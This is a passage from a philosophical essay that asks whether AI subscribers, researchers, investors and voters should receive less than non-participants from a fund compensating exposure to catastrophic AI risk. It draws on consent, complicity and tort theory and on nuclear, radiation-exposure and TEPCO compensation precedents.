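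Real contributions wouldn't divide so neatly, and the researcher's would be larger. But even if she accounted for one ten-thousandth of the total risk, which would be a lot for one employee, she would lose only $10. The saver who sells her shares and the voter who stays at home also remain in nearly as much danger as before.

In Häggström's example, a taxi driver reaches a canal bridge that is starting to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. In a modified version, the driver doesn't ask, the doors are locked, and one passenger buys a bottle of water from him as he speeds up. She is in the same danger as the rest of her family, and few people would think that buying the water gives her less to complain about.

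The argument is weaker for catastrophes that some people could avoid. A subscriber who lets an AI agent manage her bank account may be more exposed to a large cyberattack than a farmer who keeps his savings in cash. If she knew about this extra exposure, she may have accepted it, because she could have avoided it. A fund could reduce only the part of her claim that comes from the extra exposure. For a researcher whose work makes models safer, the extra exposure would be negative, because she would be in slightly more danger if she quit.

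A developer might reply that participants could remove the danger together, since frontier development would probably stop if every customer cancelled, every researcher resigned and every investor sold. But no participant controls what the others do, and a person can't consent on behalf of a billion strangers. Participants' ability to stop development together may be a reason to hold them partly responsible for the danger, but responsibility is a different ground from consent for reducing their claims.

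Some participants also have little choice about taking part. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that people asked for consent in computing may have no practical choice but to give it. An office worker might lose her job if she refused to use a chatbot her employer requires. If she uses it only because she can't afford to be unemployed, her use is poor evidence that she willingly accepts anything about it. Someone who subscribes for recipes chooses the chatbot freely, since she could use cookbooks instead, but she would face the catastrophic risk even if she didn't subscribe.

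### Giving up a claim without escaping the danger

The best reply to the exit argument is that a person can give up a claim without changing her exposure to the danger. A pedestrian with a broken leg can sign a settlement that releases the driver who hit her, which ends her claim even though she can no longer avoid the accident. Giving up a claim in this way is called a waiver, and it depends on what the person decides and communicates. Suppose one passenger in the taxi shouts "Go on, jump it!" She can't get out, and the driver was going to do it anyway. Still, she has less to complain about than her sister, who begged him to stop.

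This reply is correct, and it limits the exit argument. The argument shows that participation is very weak evidence that people have given up their claims, but not that they are unable to give them up. We can infer that a spectator accepts the danger of the racetrack because someone who didn't accept it would probably have stayed away. Someone who rejects the risk from AI has much less reason to cancel her subscription, since she would lose the chatbot and remain in danger. People who accept the risk and people who hate it may therefore subscribe at similar rates.

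Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose that 10% of people really accept the risk from AI and would give up their claims. Of these people, 30% subscribe, compared with 25% of everyone else, because a few opponents boycott AI on principle. The share of subscribers who have given up their claims is then

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.25) ≈ 12%.

Learning that someone subscribes raises the probability of a waiver only from 10% to 12%. If 10% of people accept the danger of the racetrack, and 30% of them attend compared with 1% of everyone else, then learning that someone attends raises the probability that they accept the danger from 10% to 77%. Attendance is much better evidence than subscribing because people who object to the danger can avoid it by staying away.

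A clear statement would be better evidence that someone has waived her exposure claim. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that consent is partly a mental act, which requires certain beliefs and intentions, and partly a communicative act, in which a person relies on social and legal norms to give someone else permission. A waiver would plausibly need both. A person would have to know that a developer might owe her something for the risk, decide that she doesn't want it, and tell the developer or the public. She could sign a declaration, or return a payment from a compensation fund with a note explaining why. Most subscribers have probably never heard of an exposure claim, so they are unlikely to have meant to give one up by buying a chatbot subscription.

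A developer that lacks people's actual consent might appeal to one of two substitutes, which Simons distinguishes in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*. It could claim apparent consent, arguing that it reasonably believed its customers accepted the danger. That would be hard to believe if the company knew that people buy its product to write emails. It could also claim hypothetical consent, arguing that people would have agreed if asked. But Häggström cites polls suggesting that, at least in the West, a majority wants to slow the race towards superintelligence. Even if hypothetical consent were valid, it would cover the farmer as well as the subscriber, so it would be no reason to pay the subscriber less.

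Some people have endorsed the risk. Häggström describes how the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would find acceptable. Aaronson put his own at 2%, because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. This considered, public endorsement of a danger that nobody can escape is much better evidence of acceptance than an AI subscription.

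Even so, Aaronson's endorsement doesn't amount to a waiver. His figure is far below the double-digit risk that Häggström thinks people now face, so it might not cover the actual danger. It also concerns whether AI development should continue, and someone who wants it to continue may, like the test pilot, still expect a fee. People also don't have to be customers to give this kind of endorsement. Someone who has never paid for AI could announce the same figure, and a subscriber could protest outside OpenAI's offices. A fund that wanted to respect waivers would have to find out what people had said, because their purchase records would be of little help.

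### Asking eight billion people

If taking part doesn't show consent, perhaps developers should have asked everyone directly. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, explains that informed consent began in medicine to protect patients' autonomy, and that people have since proposed using it to legitimise the risks of new technology. This is difficult for a global catastrophe, because developers cannot exempt someone who refuses the risk in the way a doctor can leave a patient untreated.

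The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks informed consent is the wrong idea for large projects. If everyone affected has a veto, a single refusal stops the project. Even if 99.9% of the world's 8 billion people agreed to frontier AI, 8 million would refuse. If people don't have a veto, Hansson says in a passage quoted by Häggström, it is inappropriate to call the arrangement informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". On this view, a developer that won a large majority in a worldwide survey would still not have the informed consent of the people who said no.

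Hansson allows that informed consent may suit a company's relations with individual customers and employees. This doesn't rescue the consent view, even though the subscriber is a customer and the researcher is an employee. Customers and employees can usually refuse what a company proposes to do to them in particular. A worker at a nuclear plant, for example, can avoid the radiation inside it by quitting. But the subscriber shares the risk of extinction with eight billion other people, and being a customer gives her no more power to refuse it than the farmer has.

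Häggström agrees that the medical idea of consent doesn't fit engineering projects that affect a whole society, and notes that giving everyone a veto would have halted technological progress. He still argues that AI companies need democratic consent, which would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understand it well. He says neither exists at present. He would want such consent even if AI killed nobody, because he expects it to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform the rest of society.

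He argues about whether the companies may proceed and doesn't discuss compensation. Permission doesn't rule out compensation, because a country might vote to allow frontier AI on condition that its developers pay everyone they put at risk. Such a vote would also give no reason to pay the subscriber less than the farmer next door, since it would permit the developer to endanger both. If only Americans voted, the girl in Azerbaijan wouldn't have consented, even collectively.

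## The view that participants share responsibility for the risk

On the view that participants share responsibility, the researcher should receive less than the farmer because she helps create the danger he faces, even if she never consented to it. Vorster, the passenger who bet on the road race, lost a third of his damages on similar grounds, although the court rejected the argument that he had consented.

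Suppose a factory pollutes a river, and a few villagers earn money by dumping its waste there. They drink from the river too. If the factory later compensates the village, few people would want those who dumped the waste to get as much as their neighbours. It is less obvious how much their compensation should be reduced, or whether someone who merely bought the factory's products should also get less.

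### What courts do with a claimant who is partly to blame

English courts apply a form of comparative fault under a 1945 statute. In *Sayers v Harlow UDC* (1958), a woman was trapped in a public toilet cubicle because the door had no handle. She tried to climb out, put her weight on the toilet-roll holder and fell when it gave way. The court reduced her damages by 25%. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), Lord Denning suggested reducing damages by 25% if wearing a seat belt would have prevented the injury altogether, and by 15% if it would have made the injury considerably less serious.

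In both cases, the rule concerns only the claimant's part in her own injury. The earlier calculation of the subscriber's added risk valued her part in her own danger at a fraction of a cent, so this rule would leave her claim intact. A fund could reduce her claim noticeably only by counting the danger she helps to create for other people, which courts normally deal with separately. If a driver without a seat belt also hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian has his own claim against the driver, whatever the driver recovers for his own injuries.

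Courts sometimes refuse to help a claimant who took part in the wrongdoing, under the maxim *ex turpi causa non oritur actio* ("no action arises from a wrongful cause"). In *Pitts v Hunt* (1991), a motorcycle passenger knew that the rider was drunk, uninsured and unlicensed. The rider crashed, killing himself and injuring the passenger, who received no compensation because he had taken part in the illegal ride.

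This defence would bar the whole claim, but it requires illegal conduct, and buying a subscription or working for a developer is legal. If a court found that a developer had broken the law, a researcher who knew about it and helped might resemble the passenger. A subscriber's connection to the illegal conduct would be much weaker.

### Joining in and contributing

People usually assume that someone is responsible for a harm only if she made a difference to it and could have controlled it. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that this assumption causes problems when a group does serious harm, because each member may truthfully say that he changed nothing. In his book *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz drops the assumption and holds that individuals are responsible for what they take part in, even if their part makes no difference to the outcome.

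Shared responsibility depends on a participatory intention, which is an individual's intention to do her part in something that a group does together. The researcher has one, since she intends to help her company build a more capable model. She would share responsibility even if a colleague could have done the same work a day later. Kutz gives a similar example of someone who helps to design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerously defective fuel system.

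The subscriber intends to write an email. She may not intend to take part in building superintelligence, just as a man buying bread doesn't intend to take part in running a bakery. Kutz's list of troubling connections to harm also includes owning stock in a company that does business with a repressive country, and being a citizen of a country that recklessly bombs another. The saver and the voter therefore raise the kind of problem he wants to solve, but they may not have the intention that would make them complicit.

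*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers an alternative account for professional roles, in which an employee may be complicit because her role depends on the principles that make up the organisation. This applies more clearly to a researcher whose job exists because her company wants more capable models than to a cleaner in the same building, who could do the same work at a dentist's office.

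In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that complicity requires a contribution, not just participation. They count a person as complicit if she voluntarily does something that contributes to another's wrongdoing and knows that it does, or is culpably ignorant of it, even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose. How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her own act, how much she contributes and how far she shares the purpose. They measure her contribution by factors such as how central it is, how close it is to the wrong and whether it can be reversed.

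The researcher scores highly on most of these factors. She knows what she contributes, her work may be central, and she shares the aim of building the model, though she doesn't want a catastrophe. The subscriber's contribution is small and distant, and she may not know that her fee helps pay for the next model. The office worker whose employer requires her to use a chatbot may deserve no blame. A saver who doesn't know what her pension fund owns is complicit only if she ought to have found out.

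Kutz can explain why the researcher should get less than the subscriber, and so can Lepora and Goodin. But a person can be complicit only in a wrong. Some people think a careful developer may build frontier AI as long as it compensates everyone it endangers. If they are right, and the developer is careful and pays, the researcher has helped it do something permissible. An argument for reducing her claim would then need a basis other than complicity.

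### Risks that people impose on each other

The legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) argues in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* that victims have a right to recover for harm from nonreciprocal risks, meaning risks greater in degree and different in kind from those they impose on the defendant. A pilot endangers the people under his flight path, who do nothing comparable to him, so he should pay if he crashes into a house. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, neither should have to pay unless he flew negligently.

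In Fletcher's view, a defendant who acted reasonably can still be liable. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a 1910 case from Minnesota, a captain kept his ship tied to a dock during a two-day storm, when setting out to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship damaged the dock, and the shipowner had to pay $500. Fletcher argues that the result would have been different if two sailors had tied their ships to the same buoy, because each would have endangered the other's ship.

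He explains contributory negligence in the same way. A victim who creates an excessive risk makes the risks mutual again, and can no longer complain that the defendant left him less secure. This gives a reason to reduce participants' claims without having to show that anyone did wrong. Participants contribute a little to the danger everybody faces, while the farmer imposes no comparable risk on anyone.

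However, Fletcher compares the risks each side imposes on the other. The subscriber adds very little to the chance that AI kills OpenAI's chief executive, while OpenAI adds far more to the chance that AI kills the subscriber, so her claim against the company survives. Any claim against another subscriber would cancel out, because they endanger each other equally. Even the researcher's contribution to the risk is probably thousands of times smaller than her employer's.

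Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care about nonreciprocity. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. The developer could avoid the risk by stopping, and it takes much of the profit. The farmer can do nothing about the risk and may gain little. The researcher is in between, because she can't escape the danger by resigning but can stop adding to it, and she receives a high salary. Slavny's considerations might therefore lead to much the same ranking as Fletcher's principle, but with more weight on what the researcher earns.

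### What one member of a group owes

A calculation shows how large a deduction for responsibility could be. Let *P* be the number of people at risk, *N* the size of a group of participants, *s* the group's share of responsibility for the risk and *c* each person's claim. If the members share responsibility equally, each is responsible for *s*/*N* of the risk.

Her contribution to her own danger is then worth (*s*/*N*) × *c*, which is negligible for any large group. But she adds to everyone else's danger as well. The claims of everyone at risk add up to *P* × *c*, so her share of the total is

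(*s*/*N*) × *P* × *c* = *s* × (*P*/*N*) × *c*.

Suppose 1.2 billion of the world's 8 billion people use ChatGPT every week, so *P*/*N* is about 6.7. If these users are together responsible for 15% of the risk, each owes 0.15 × 6.7 × $100,000 = $100,000, which equals her own claim.

The 15% figure is also the users' share of the world's population. In general, a group's members lose their entire claims when the group's share of responsibility equals its share of humanity. If all 8 billion people were equally responsible, everyone would owe as much as they were due, like the sailors at the buoy, and nobody would receive anything.

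The result is much harsher for small groups. Suppose that 10,000 employees of frontier developers are together responsible for 1% of the risk. Each employee's contribution to her own danger is worth ten cents, but her contribution to everyone's danger is worth $800 million, or 8,000 times her claim.

| Group | Group's share of responsibility | Deduction per member | What remains of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
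| 1.2 billion users | 1% | $6,667 | $93,333 |
| 1.2 billion users | 7.5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1.2 billion users | 15% | $100,000 | $0 |
| 1.2 billion users | 30% | $200,000 | A debt of $100,000 |
| 10,000 employees | 0.0001% | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| 10,000 employees | 1% | $800 million | A debt of $799.9 million |

A share of responsibility tends either to leave a claim almost intact or to make the claimant owe more than they are owed. For the deduction to be between 10% and 90%, a participant's personal share, *s*/*N*, has to fall between about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The top of that range is only nine times the bottom, whereas if users and employees were each responsible for 1% as groups, an employee's personal share would be 120,000 times a user's. Most participants are therefore unlikely to fall inside the range.

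In practice, a fund would reduce the researcher's claim to zero but would not bill her for $800 million. A subscriber whose share exactly equalled her own claim would also get nothing, so the fund would treat the two the same even though the researcher was responsible for thousands of times more risk.

The developer might ask for a discount because its users share the responsibility. If users are responsible for 15%, the developers and everyone else involved owe the other 85%, or $680 trillion, which is exactly enough to pay $100,000 to each of the 6.8 billion people who don't use ChatGPT. But only developers that pay in full can make this argument. A $1 trillion fund would cover about one eight-hundredth of the claims, so the companies behind it would already be paying far less than their share. Any money taken from the users' compensation should then go to the farmer.

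### Unequal shares and shared blame

The calculation assumes that everyone in a group is equally responsible, which is clearly false. A company that runs thousands of AI agents does more for OpenAI's business than someone who occasionally asks for a recipe. Suppose that users are together responsible for 10% of the risk, and that the heaviest 1% of users account for half of that. If all users were equally responsible, each would lose two-thirds of her claim. Under this split, 99% of users would lose about a third, while the other 12 million would each owe 33 times their claim.

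Employees' contributions to the risk vary even more. A chief scientist and a receptionist don't contribute equally, and a researcher who makes models safer may reduce the total risk. On this view, her compensation shouldn't be reduced because she works there, even if a close colleague loses all of theirs.

The calculation also makes the more controversial assumption that responsibility divides into shares that add up to 100%. In *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), Lepora and Goodin distinguish complicity from full cooperation in wrongdoing. People who fully cooperate are co-principals, and each bears "the full responsibility, shared with all co-principals". If three people rob a bank together, each is responsible for the whole robbery. If the researcher is a co-principal, dividing her group's 1% by 10,000 greatly understates her responsibility, and she loses her claim however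 the group's share is calculated. The developer also can't cite its users' involvement to pay less compensation, because their involvement doesn't reduce its own responsibility.

Someone who is only complicit makes a secondary contribution, and Lepora and Goodin think such contributions come in degrees. This might allow the partial reductions that the calculation makes so unlikely. A fund could decide that a subscriber is slightly to blame and reduce her claim by 5%, without working out her share of an $800 trillion bill. Degrees of blame don't have to add up to 100%, so this would be consistent. But such a reduction looks more like a small fine than compensation for the danger she creates. Its supporters would need to explain why a compensation fund should impose fines, and how it would choose the amount.

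### Whether one subscription makes a difference

The subscriber may reply that she has contributed nothing, because OpenAI would train the same models if she cancelled. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers a similar reply from a shopper who thinks that buying one chicken can't affect a factory farm. Suppose that every 1,000th purchase triggers an order for another 1,000 chickens. Most purchases then have no effect, but each has a one in 1,000 chance of making 1,000 more chickens suffer, so on average each purchase makes one more chicken suffer.

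A similar argument applies to AI. If a developer builds another data centre for every million new subscribers, each new subscription has a one in a million chance of causing one to be built. The subscriber's expected contribution therefore equals the average contribution, and the formula *s*/*N* relies on this equality.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that the expected effect can be far below the average. He imagines Richard, who sells paper T-shirts online. Richard prints 20,000 every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. A customer who knows Richard's sales history can be almost certain that her purchase won't trigger the larger print run, so her expected effect on the number of T-shirts is close to zero.

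Budolfson adds that this casts doubt on the idea that shoppers are complicit in what they buy, because a shopper whose purchase doesn't change a factory farm's revenue hasn't supported the farm. That seems less convincing for the subscriber, because OpenAI receives her fee directly, without a butcher or wholesaler in between. But her fee may not change what the company does. A developer that has already raised enough from investors for its next training run may have a large buffer, like Richard's spare T-shirts. One that depends on this month's subscriptions to buy computing power has a smaller buffer.

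Norcross argues that such attacks don't undermine the particular estimates he and Kagan gave, or show that significantly different estimates would justify buying the meat. The second point is stronger for shoppers than for a compensation fund, because a shopper only has to know whether the expected suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a chicken, while a fund has to estimate the size of the subscriber's contribution. If buffers reduce her expected effect to a tenth of the average, a $50,000 deduction becomes $5,000.

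*What Is the Point of Helping?* describes the philosopher Julia Nefsky's view that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Suppose that many wounded people are lying thirsty in a desert, and many others can each add a pint of water to a cart that will serve all the wounded. One pint makes no noticeable difference to anyone's thirst, but in Nefsky's view each person still has a reason to add one, because it can help to relieve that thirst. The subscriber's fee might similarly help to pay for a dangerous model that OpenAI would have trained anyway.

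I find this plausible as a reply to someone who denies any involvement, but a fund can't use it to work out how much to deduct. People may help to different degrees. If the degree depends on the expected effect of each contribution, the dispute between Kagan and Budolfson arises again. If it doesn't, the fund needs another way to measure help, and neither the water cart example nor Kutz's account of participatory intentions provides one.

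### Whom the experts held responsible

Nobody has measured *s* for any of these groups. The closest evidence comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, including dangerous AI capabilities and cyberattacks, experts rated how responsible seven types of actor were for addressing it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

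Developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (those who make or enforce laws and standards) received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3.

Users' share of responsibility is less clear. Saeri and colleagues report in their results that users had "at most 'moderate'" responsibility, but write in their discussion that experts gave deployers, infrastructure providers and users "moderate to high responsibility across many risks". Both passages place users below developers, though by different amounts. The experts also considered users and the affected public the most vulnerable to the risks.

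In a comment about unfair discrimination by AI systems, one expert dissented and wanted to hold users more responsible than developers of general-purpose AI. The expert compared AI to a knife and argued that holding manufacturers responsible for stabbings would only lead them to make blunt knives. This argument applies better to a company that knowingly uses a biased hiring tool than to a subscriber who uses AI for recipes, which has nothing to do with how a catastrophe might start. Saeri and colleagues argue that, for the most severe risks, action by end users would come too late or be too small to prevent the harm.

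The survey supports treating the developer as the main debtor, but it can't provide a value for *s* because its definition of responsibility combines an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so and its causal influence on the harm. Only causal influence resembles a share of the risk already imposed. A government could deserve a 5 because it has the power to regulate, even if it has done little to create the danger.

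The categories don't match the five claimants well either. "AI user" includes companies as well as individuals, and there is no separate category for a developer's employees, its investors or the people who vote for pro-AI politicians. The ratings also can't be read as percentages, since a 3 doesn't mean three-fifths as much responsibility as a 5. The 1.2 billion users would lose half their claims if they bore 7.5% of the responsibility and everything if they bore 15%, and a five-point scale is much too coarse to tell those shares apart.

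## The view that taking part should make no difference

If nobody can measure how far participants are responsible for the danger, a fund could pay everyone the same. A better argument for equal claims is that an exposure claim rests on the risk that other people impose on someone's life. The subscriber's life is worth as much as the farmer's, and cancelling her subscription would barely reduce her danger, so on this view they should receive the same amount.

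### Equal exposure

Suppose a drunk driver hits two pedestrians and each breaks a leg. One of them owes $5,000 in parking fines. The driver can't subtract the fines from her damages, because she doesn't owe him the money. Similarly, if the researcher has endangered the farmer, she may owe the farmer something, but that gives her employer, who hired her to do the work, no reason to pay her less compensation for the danger it put her in.

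The argument is weaker when the money comes from a fixed fund, because paying the researcher leaves less for the farmer, who is one of the people she endangered. Equal exposure shows that their claims start out equal, but he could still ask the fund to reduce hers because she contributed to the danger. Supporters of equal claims therefore need a reason for the fund to disregard his complaint. They could argue that it is wrong to deny people compensation because of their choices, that checking everyone's choices would cost too much, or that taxes are a better way to deal with what participants gained.

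### Anderson's objection to abandoning people

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes the moral argument in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She criticises luck egalitarianism, the view that society should compensate people for disadvantages that come from bad luck but not for those that come from their own choices. In one of her examples, an uninsured driver carelessly makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. The paramedics learn that he was at fault and leave him to die. A strict luck egalitarian would have to accept that he has no claim to their help. Anderson similarly worries that miners and firefighters could lose their claim to help because they chose dangerous work.

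Anderson's objection matters little if a fund refuses to pay the subscriber $125, because the refusal would not leave her to die. It would matter much more if AI took most people's jobs and they had to live on payments from the windfall. Bostrom and colleagues imagined a future in which everyone gets $40,000 a year. A fund that excluded the subscriber from those payments because she had once paid for a chatbot could deprive her of her only income.

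Even then, Anderson's argument supports a guaranteed minimum more clearly than equal payments. She wants everyone to have what they need to live as an equal citizen, but she doesn't think society has to compensate people for every loss that results from a bad choice. So she could accept a scheme that paid the subscriber enough to live on and the farmer more.

Luck egalitarians can reply that distributive justice isn't the only thing that matters. In *Health, Luck, and Justice* (2010), Shlomi Segall argues that a concern for basic needs can explain why doctors should treat reckless patients.

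They can also question whether the subscriber chose the danger. Ronald Dworkin distinguished in 1981 between option luck, which is how a deliberate gamble turns out, and brute luck, which comes from risks that people didn't deliberately take. The casino loss in the earlier example was bad option luck, and losing the barn to lightning was bad brute luck. The subscriber could have declined the chatbot but not the risk of extinction, so that risk looks like brute luck for her as well as for the farmer. A luck egalitarian who accepts this should treat their claims as equal, even without Anderson's argument.

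### What nuclear operators give up after a major accident

American law comes close to giving all victims of nuclear accidents equal claims to compensation. In 1966, the U.S. Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act, which governs this compensation, to deal with defences that might stop victims from receiving it. The current version in the U.S. Code lets regulators require reactor operators to give up any defence based on the claimant's conduct. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2022) publishes a model insurance policy in which the operator and its insurers expressly give up the defences of contributory negligence and assumption of risk.

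Suppose a reactor contaminates a town. One resident buys electricity from the plant, another owns shares in it, a third voted for the mayor who brought it there, and a fourth campaigned against it for years. If the rule applies, the operator can't argue that the first three accepted the danger, so they can claim on the same terms as the campaigner. The model policy even covers the operator's own property away from the plant, paying what the operator would have owed if the property had belonged to someone else. But the operator paid for that cover, whereas the farmer has bought no insurance against AI.

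The rule doesn't protect a person who deliberately caused the accident, and an operator can still argue that a claimant failed to take reasonable steps to limit her losses. It also excludes people who work at the site if workers' compensation covers their injuries. That makes the case less helpful for the researcher, although the excluded workers have another source of money. The exclusion is also fairly narrow. Someone who is only building a new reactor at the site, before it has an operating licence, keeps the same protection as an outsider if the job doesn't involve nuclear material.

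Operators give up these defences only after a major accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, a substantial amount of radiation must escape and cause substantial damage outside the site. Five deaths or hospitalisations within 30 days would count as substantial damage, as would $5 million in losses. Claimants still have to prove what they lost and that the accident caused it.

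After a smaller accident, the operator can use whatever defences ordinary law allows. The claimant's conduct also matters under another section of the U.S. Code, which lets the government settle claims of up to $5,000 for damage from explosions in its own programmes, but not if the claimant's negligence contributed to the damage.

An AI catastrophe would easily be large enough to count as a major accident, so the nuclear rule gives some support for ignoring participation. But the rule has a practical purpose, to make recovery easier after a disaster, and someone could share that aim while thinking that participants deserve less. The rule also gives nothing to people who faced a risk but came to no harm.

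If the claims might exceed the legal limit on liability, a court can approve a plan for dividing the money. The plan must set priorities between claimants so that the division is as fair as possible, and must set money aside for illnesses discovered later. The campaigner might argue that he should be paid before the shareholder. However, the types of claim Congress listed are personal injury, property damage and later illness, and none of them depends on whether the claimant supported the plant.

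Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would have to carry insurance, and they would be liable for catastrophic losses without proof of fault and lose most defences based on what the claimant did. If a cyberattack by an AI system emptied the bank accounts of a subscriber and a farmer, both could claim on equal terms. Trout's main argument is that liability should give incentives to developers, who can usually prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else. The proposal covers losses that companies can insure, so it doesn't extend to human extinction.

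Everyone who claims compensation for a vaccine injury took part by being vaccinated. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes international schemes that paid people injured by COVID-19 vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. The schemes did so even though many of these people had chosen the vaccine for their own protection. But a vaccinated person may also protect her neighbours from infection, while someone who pays for a chatbot does nothing comparable for the farmer.

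### Payments for radiation from nuclear weapons

The United States has also paid people who became ill after exposure to radiation from its nuclear weapons programme. Under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, people who lived downwind of the Nevada tests can claim if they later developed certain cancers. Most originally had to show that they had been in an affected area for at least two years, which Congress cut to one year in 2025. People who took part in the tests on site can also claim, as can uranium workers with certain diseases. None of them has to prove that radiation caused the illness. Congress set up a separate scheme for nuclear weapons workers in 2000.

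| Group | Standard payment before July 2025 | Standard payment since |
|---|---|---|
| People living downwind | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Test-site participants | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Uranium workers | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Nuclear weapons workers (separate scheme) | $150,000 and medical care | $150,000 and medical care |

For decades, the people closest to the weapons programme received the most compensation. A uranium miner who had earned wages from the programme got twice as much as a schoolteacher who lived downwind, and he could claim another $50,000 through the workers' scheme. If taking part weakened a claim, the schoolteacher should have received more.

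But Congress may have had other reasons for the difference. Miners often received larger doses, and the 1990 Act described them as involuntarily exposed. Federal officials had studied the danger from radon in the mines without properly warning the miners. Someone could support full payment for these miners and still think a researcher who understood the danger from AI should get less. Despite its name, the Act also requires claimants to be ill, not just exposed.

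### TEPCO's evacuated employees

A dispute in Japan is closer to the researcher's case, because the claimants worked for Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima No. 1 nuclear plant. The accident there in 2011 forced people, including TEPCO employees, to leave the surrounding towns. Some of these employees received compensation, as other evacuees did.

TEPCO later demanded that employees return the money. *TEPCO Demands Its Own Employees to Return the Nuclear Accident Compensation Money* (2014) quotes a report in the Japanese newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* that the company had been making these demands since the spring of 2013. It asked individual employees for sums from several million yen to more than ten million, and the confirmed total appeared to exceed ¥100 million. A week after that report, Mainichi's *TEPCO demands families of employees return compensation for evacuation*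 (2014) reported that the company was also demanding money back from employees' families.

Employees and their families also took claims to an official dispute resolution centre. By late March 2014, TEPCO had rejected the centre's proposed settlements in 21 of these cases, according to *TEPCO Rejects Employee Settlements* (2014). One employee, aged 23, slept in his car after leaving a company residence near the plant, then moved into a tiny room in a company dormitory, where he became depressed and could not sleep. He sued for about ¥18 million. Another employee sued for about ¥7 million, and his lawyer said there was "no rational reason" to deny compensation only to TEPCO's staff.

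In the younger man's case, TEPCO reportedly argued that his evacuation had ended when he moved to the city of Iwaki, though it could have argued that its employees had accepted the danger or shared responsibility for it. TEPCO was also reluctant to pay people who had never worked for it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* describes TEPCO's refusal to raise monthly payments for 15,000 residents of Namie from ¥100,000 to ¥150,000.

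MEXT's *和解契約書（一部）* (2025), a record from Japan's science ministry, contains a January 2025 settlement that was more favorable to another former employee, who had fled a company dormitory in Futaba. TEPCO argued that the evacuation had ended four months after the accident, when the employee entered another dormitory. It also objected to paying for the loss of a settled life in Futaba, because the employee had lived there for less than a year and might have had to transfer elsewhere. The settlement rejected both arguments and awarded ¥9,881,958.

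That sum included ¥2.2 million for 22 months of disrupted life, at the ¥100,000 a month that national guidelines set for evacuees, and ¥7 million for the loss of a settled life in the town. Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO to pay evacuees additional 7 million yen for 'loss of hometowns'* reported the same ¥7 million for each evacuee who would probably never return home. The employee therefore received the standard amounts, with no deduction for having worked for TEPCO.

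This is good evidence that a compensation scheme can pay an employee as much as a neighbour. But it is a single settlement, and it paid for the loss of a home, which is easier to establish than a loss from exposure to risk. The employee also wasn't accused of helping to cause the accident. A claim by an engineer who had hidden a safety fault would have been a harder test and closer to the claim of a researcher who knowingly made AI more dangerous.

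### What excluding participants would achieve

Suppose again that a $1 trillion fund pays 8 billion people $125 each. If it excludes *N* of the *P* claimants, everyone else's payment rises by the fraction

*N*/(*P* − *N*).

Excluding 1.2 billion ChatGPT users would raise the other payments by about 18% (1.2/6.8), so the farmer would get $147 instead of $125. Excluding 10,000 employees of frontier developers would raise his payment by 0.000125%, or about one sixty-fourth of a cent.

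Excluding the users would also cost money, because the fund would have to find out who they were. Exclusion would free $150 billion (1.2 billion users × $125), but if the fund had to check all 8 billion people at more than $18.75 each, the checks would cost more than that and the farmer would get less than under equal payments. If the fund only halved the users' claims, checking would stop being worthwhile at about $9.40 a person.

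OpenAI's records would help, but families share accounts, and someone who used a chatbot at work may never have opened an account herself. The fund would also misclassify some people. If it wrongly counted 1% of the 6.8 billion non-users as users, 68 million people would lose their payments for something they hadn't done.

These costs matter less if the payments are larger. A fund that paid each person $12,500 could spend up to $1,875 checking each person before the farmer lost out. Employees would also be much cheaper to identify, because their companies have payroll records. So the practical argument shows only that the farmer gains almost nothing from excluding the researcher, not that she should be paid. Anyone who wants to exclude her has to argue that she deserves to be excluded.

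### Equal payments and taxes on gains

A fund could pay everyone equally while governments used taxes or levies to recover some of what participants gained from AI. The engineer who took the frontier job in the earlier example earns $200,000 a year more than he would elsewhere. A 10% levy on the extra pay would raise $20,000 a year, 160 times the single $125 payment the fund would save by excluding him. If 10,000 employees each paid that much, the levy would raise $200 million a year.

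Tax authorities already know what people earn, so they wouldn't have to examine anyone's chatbot history. But they don't know what the engineer would have earned elsewhere, so the levy would probably have to apply to pay above a fixed threshold. It would help the farmer only if the money went into the fund, and the United States could spend it on American roads instead.

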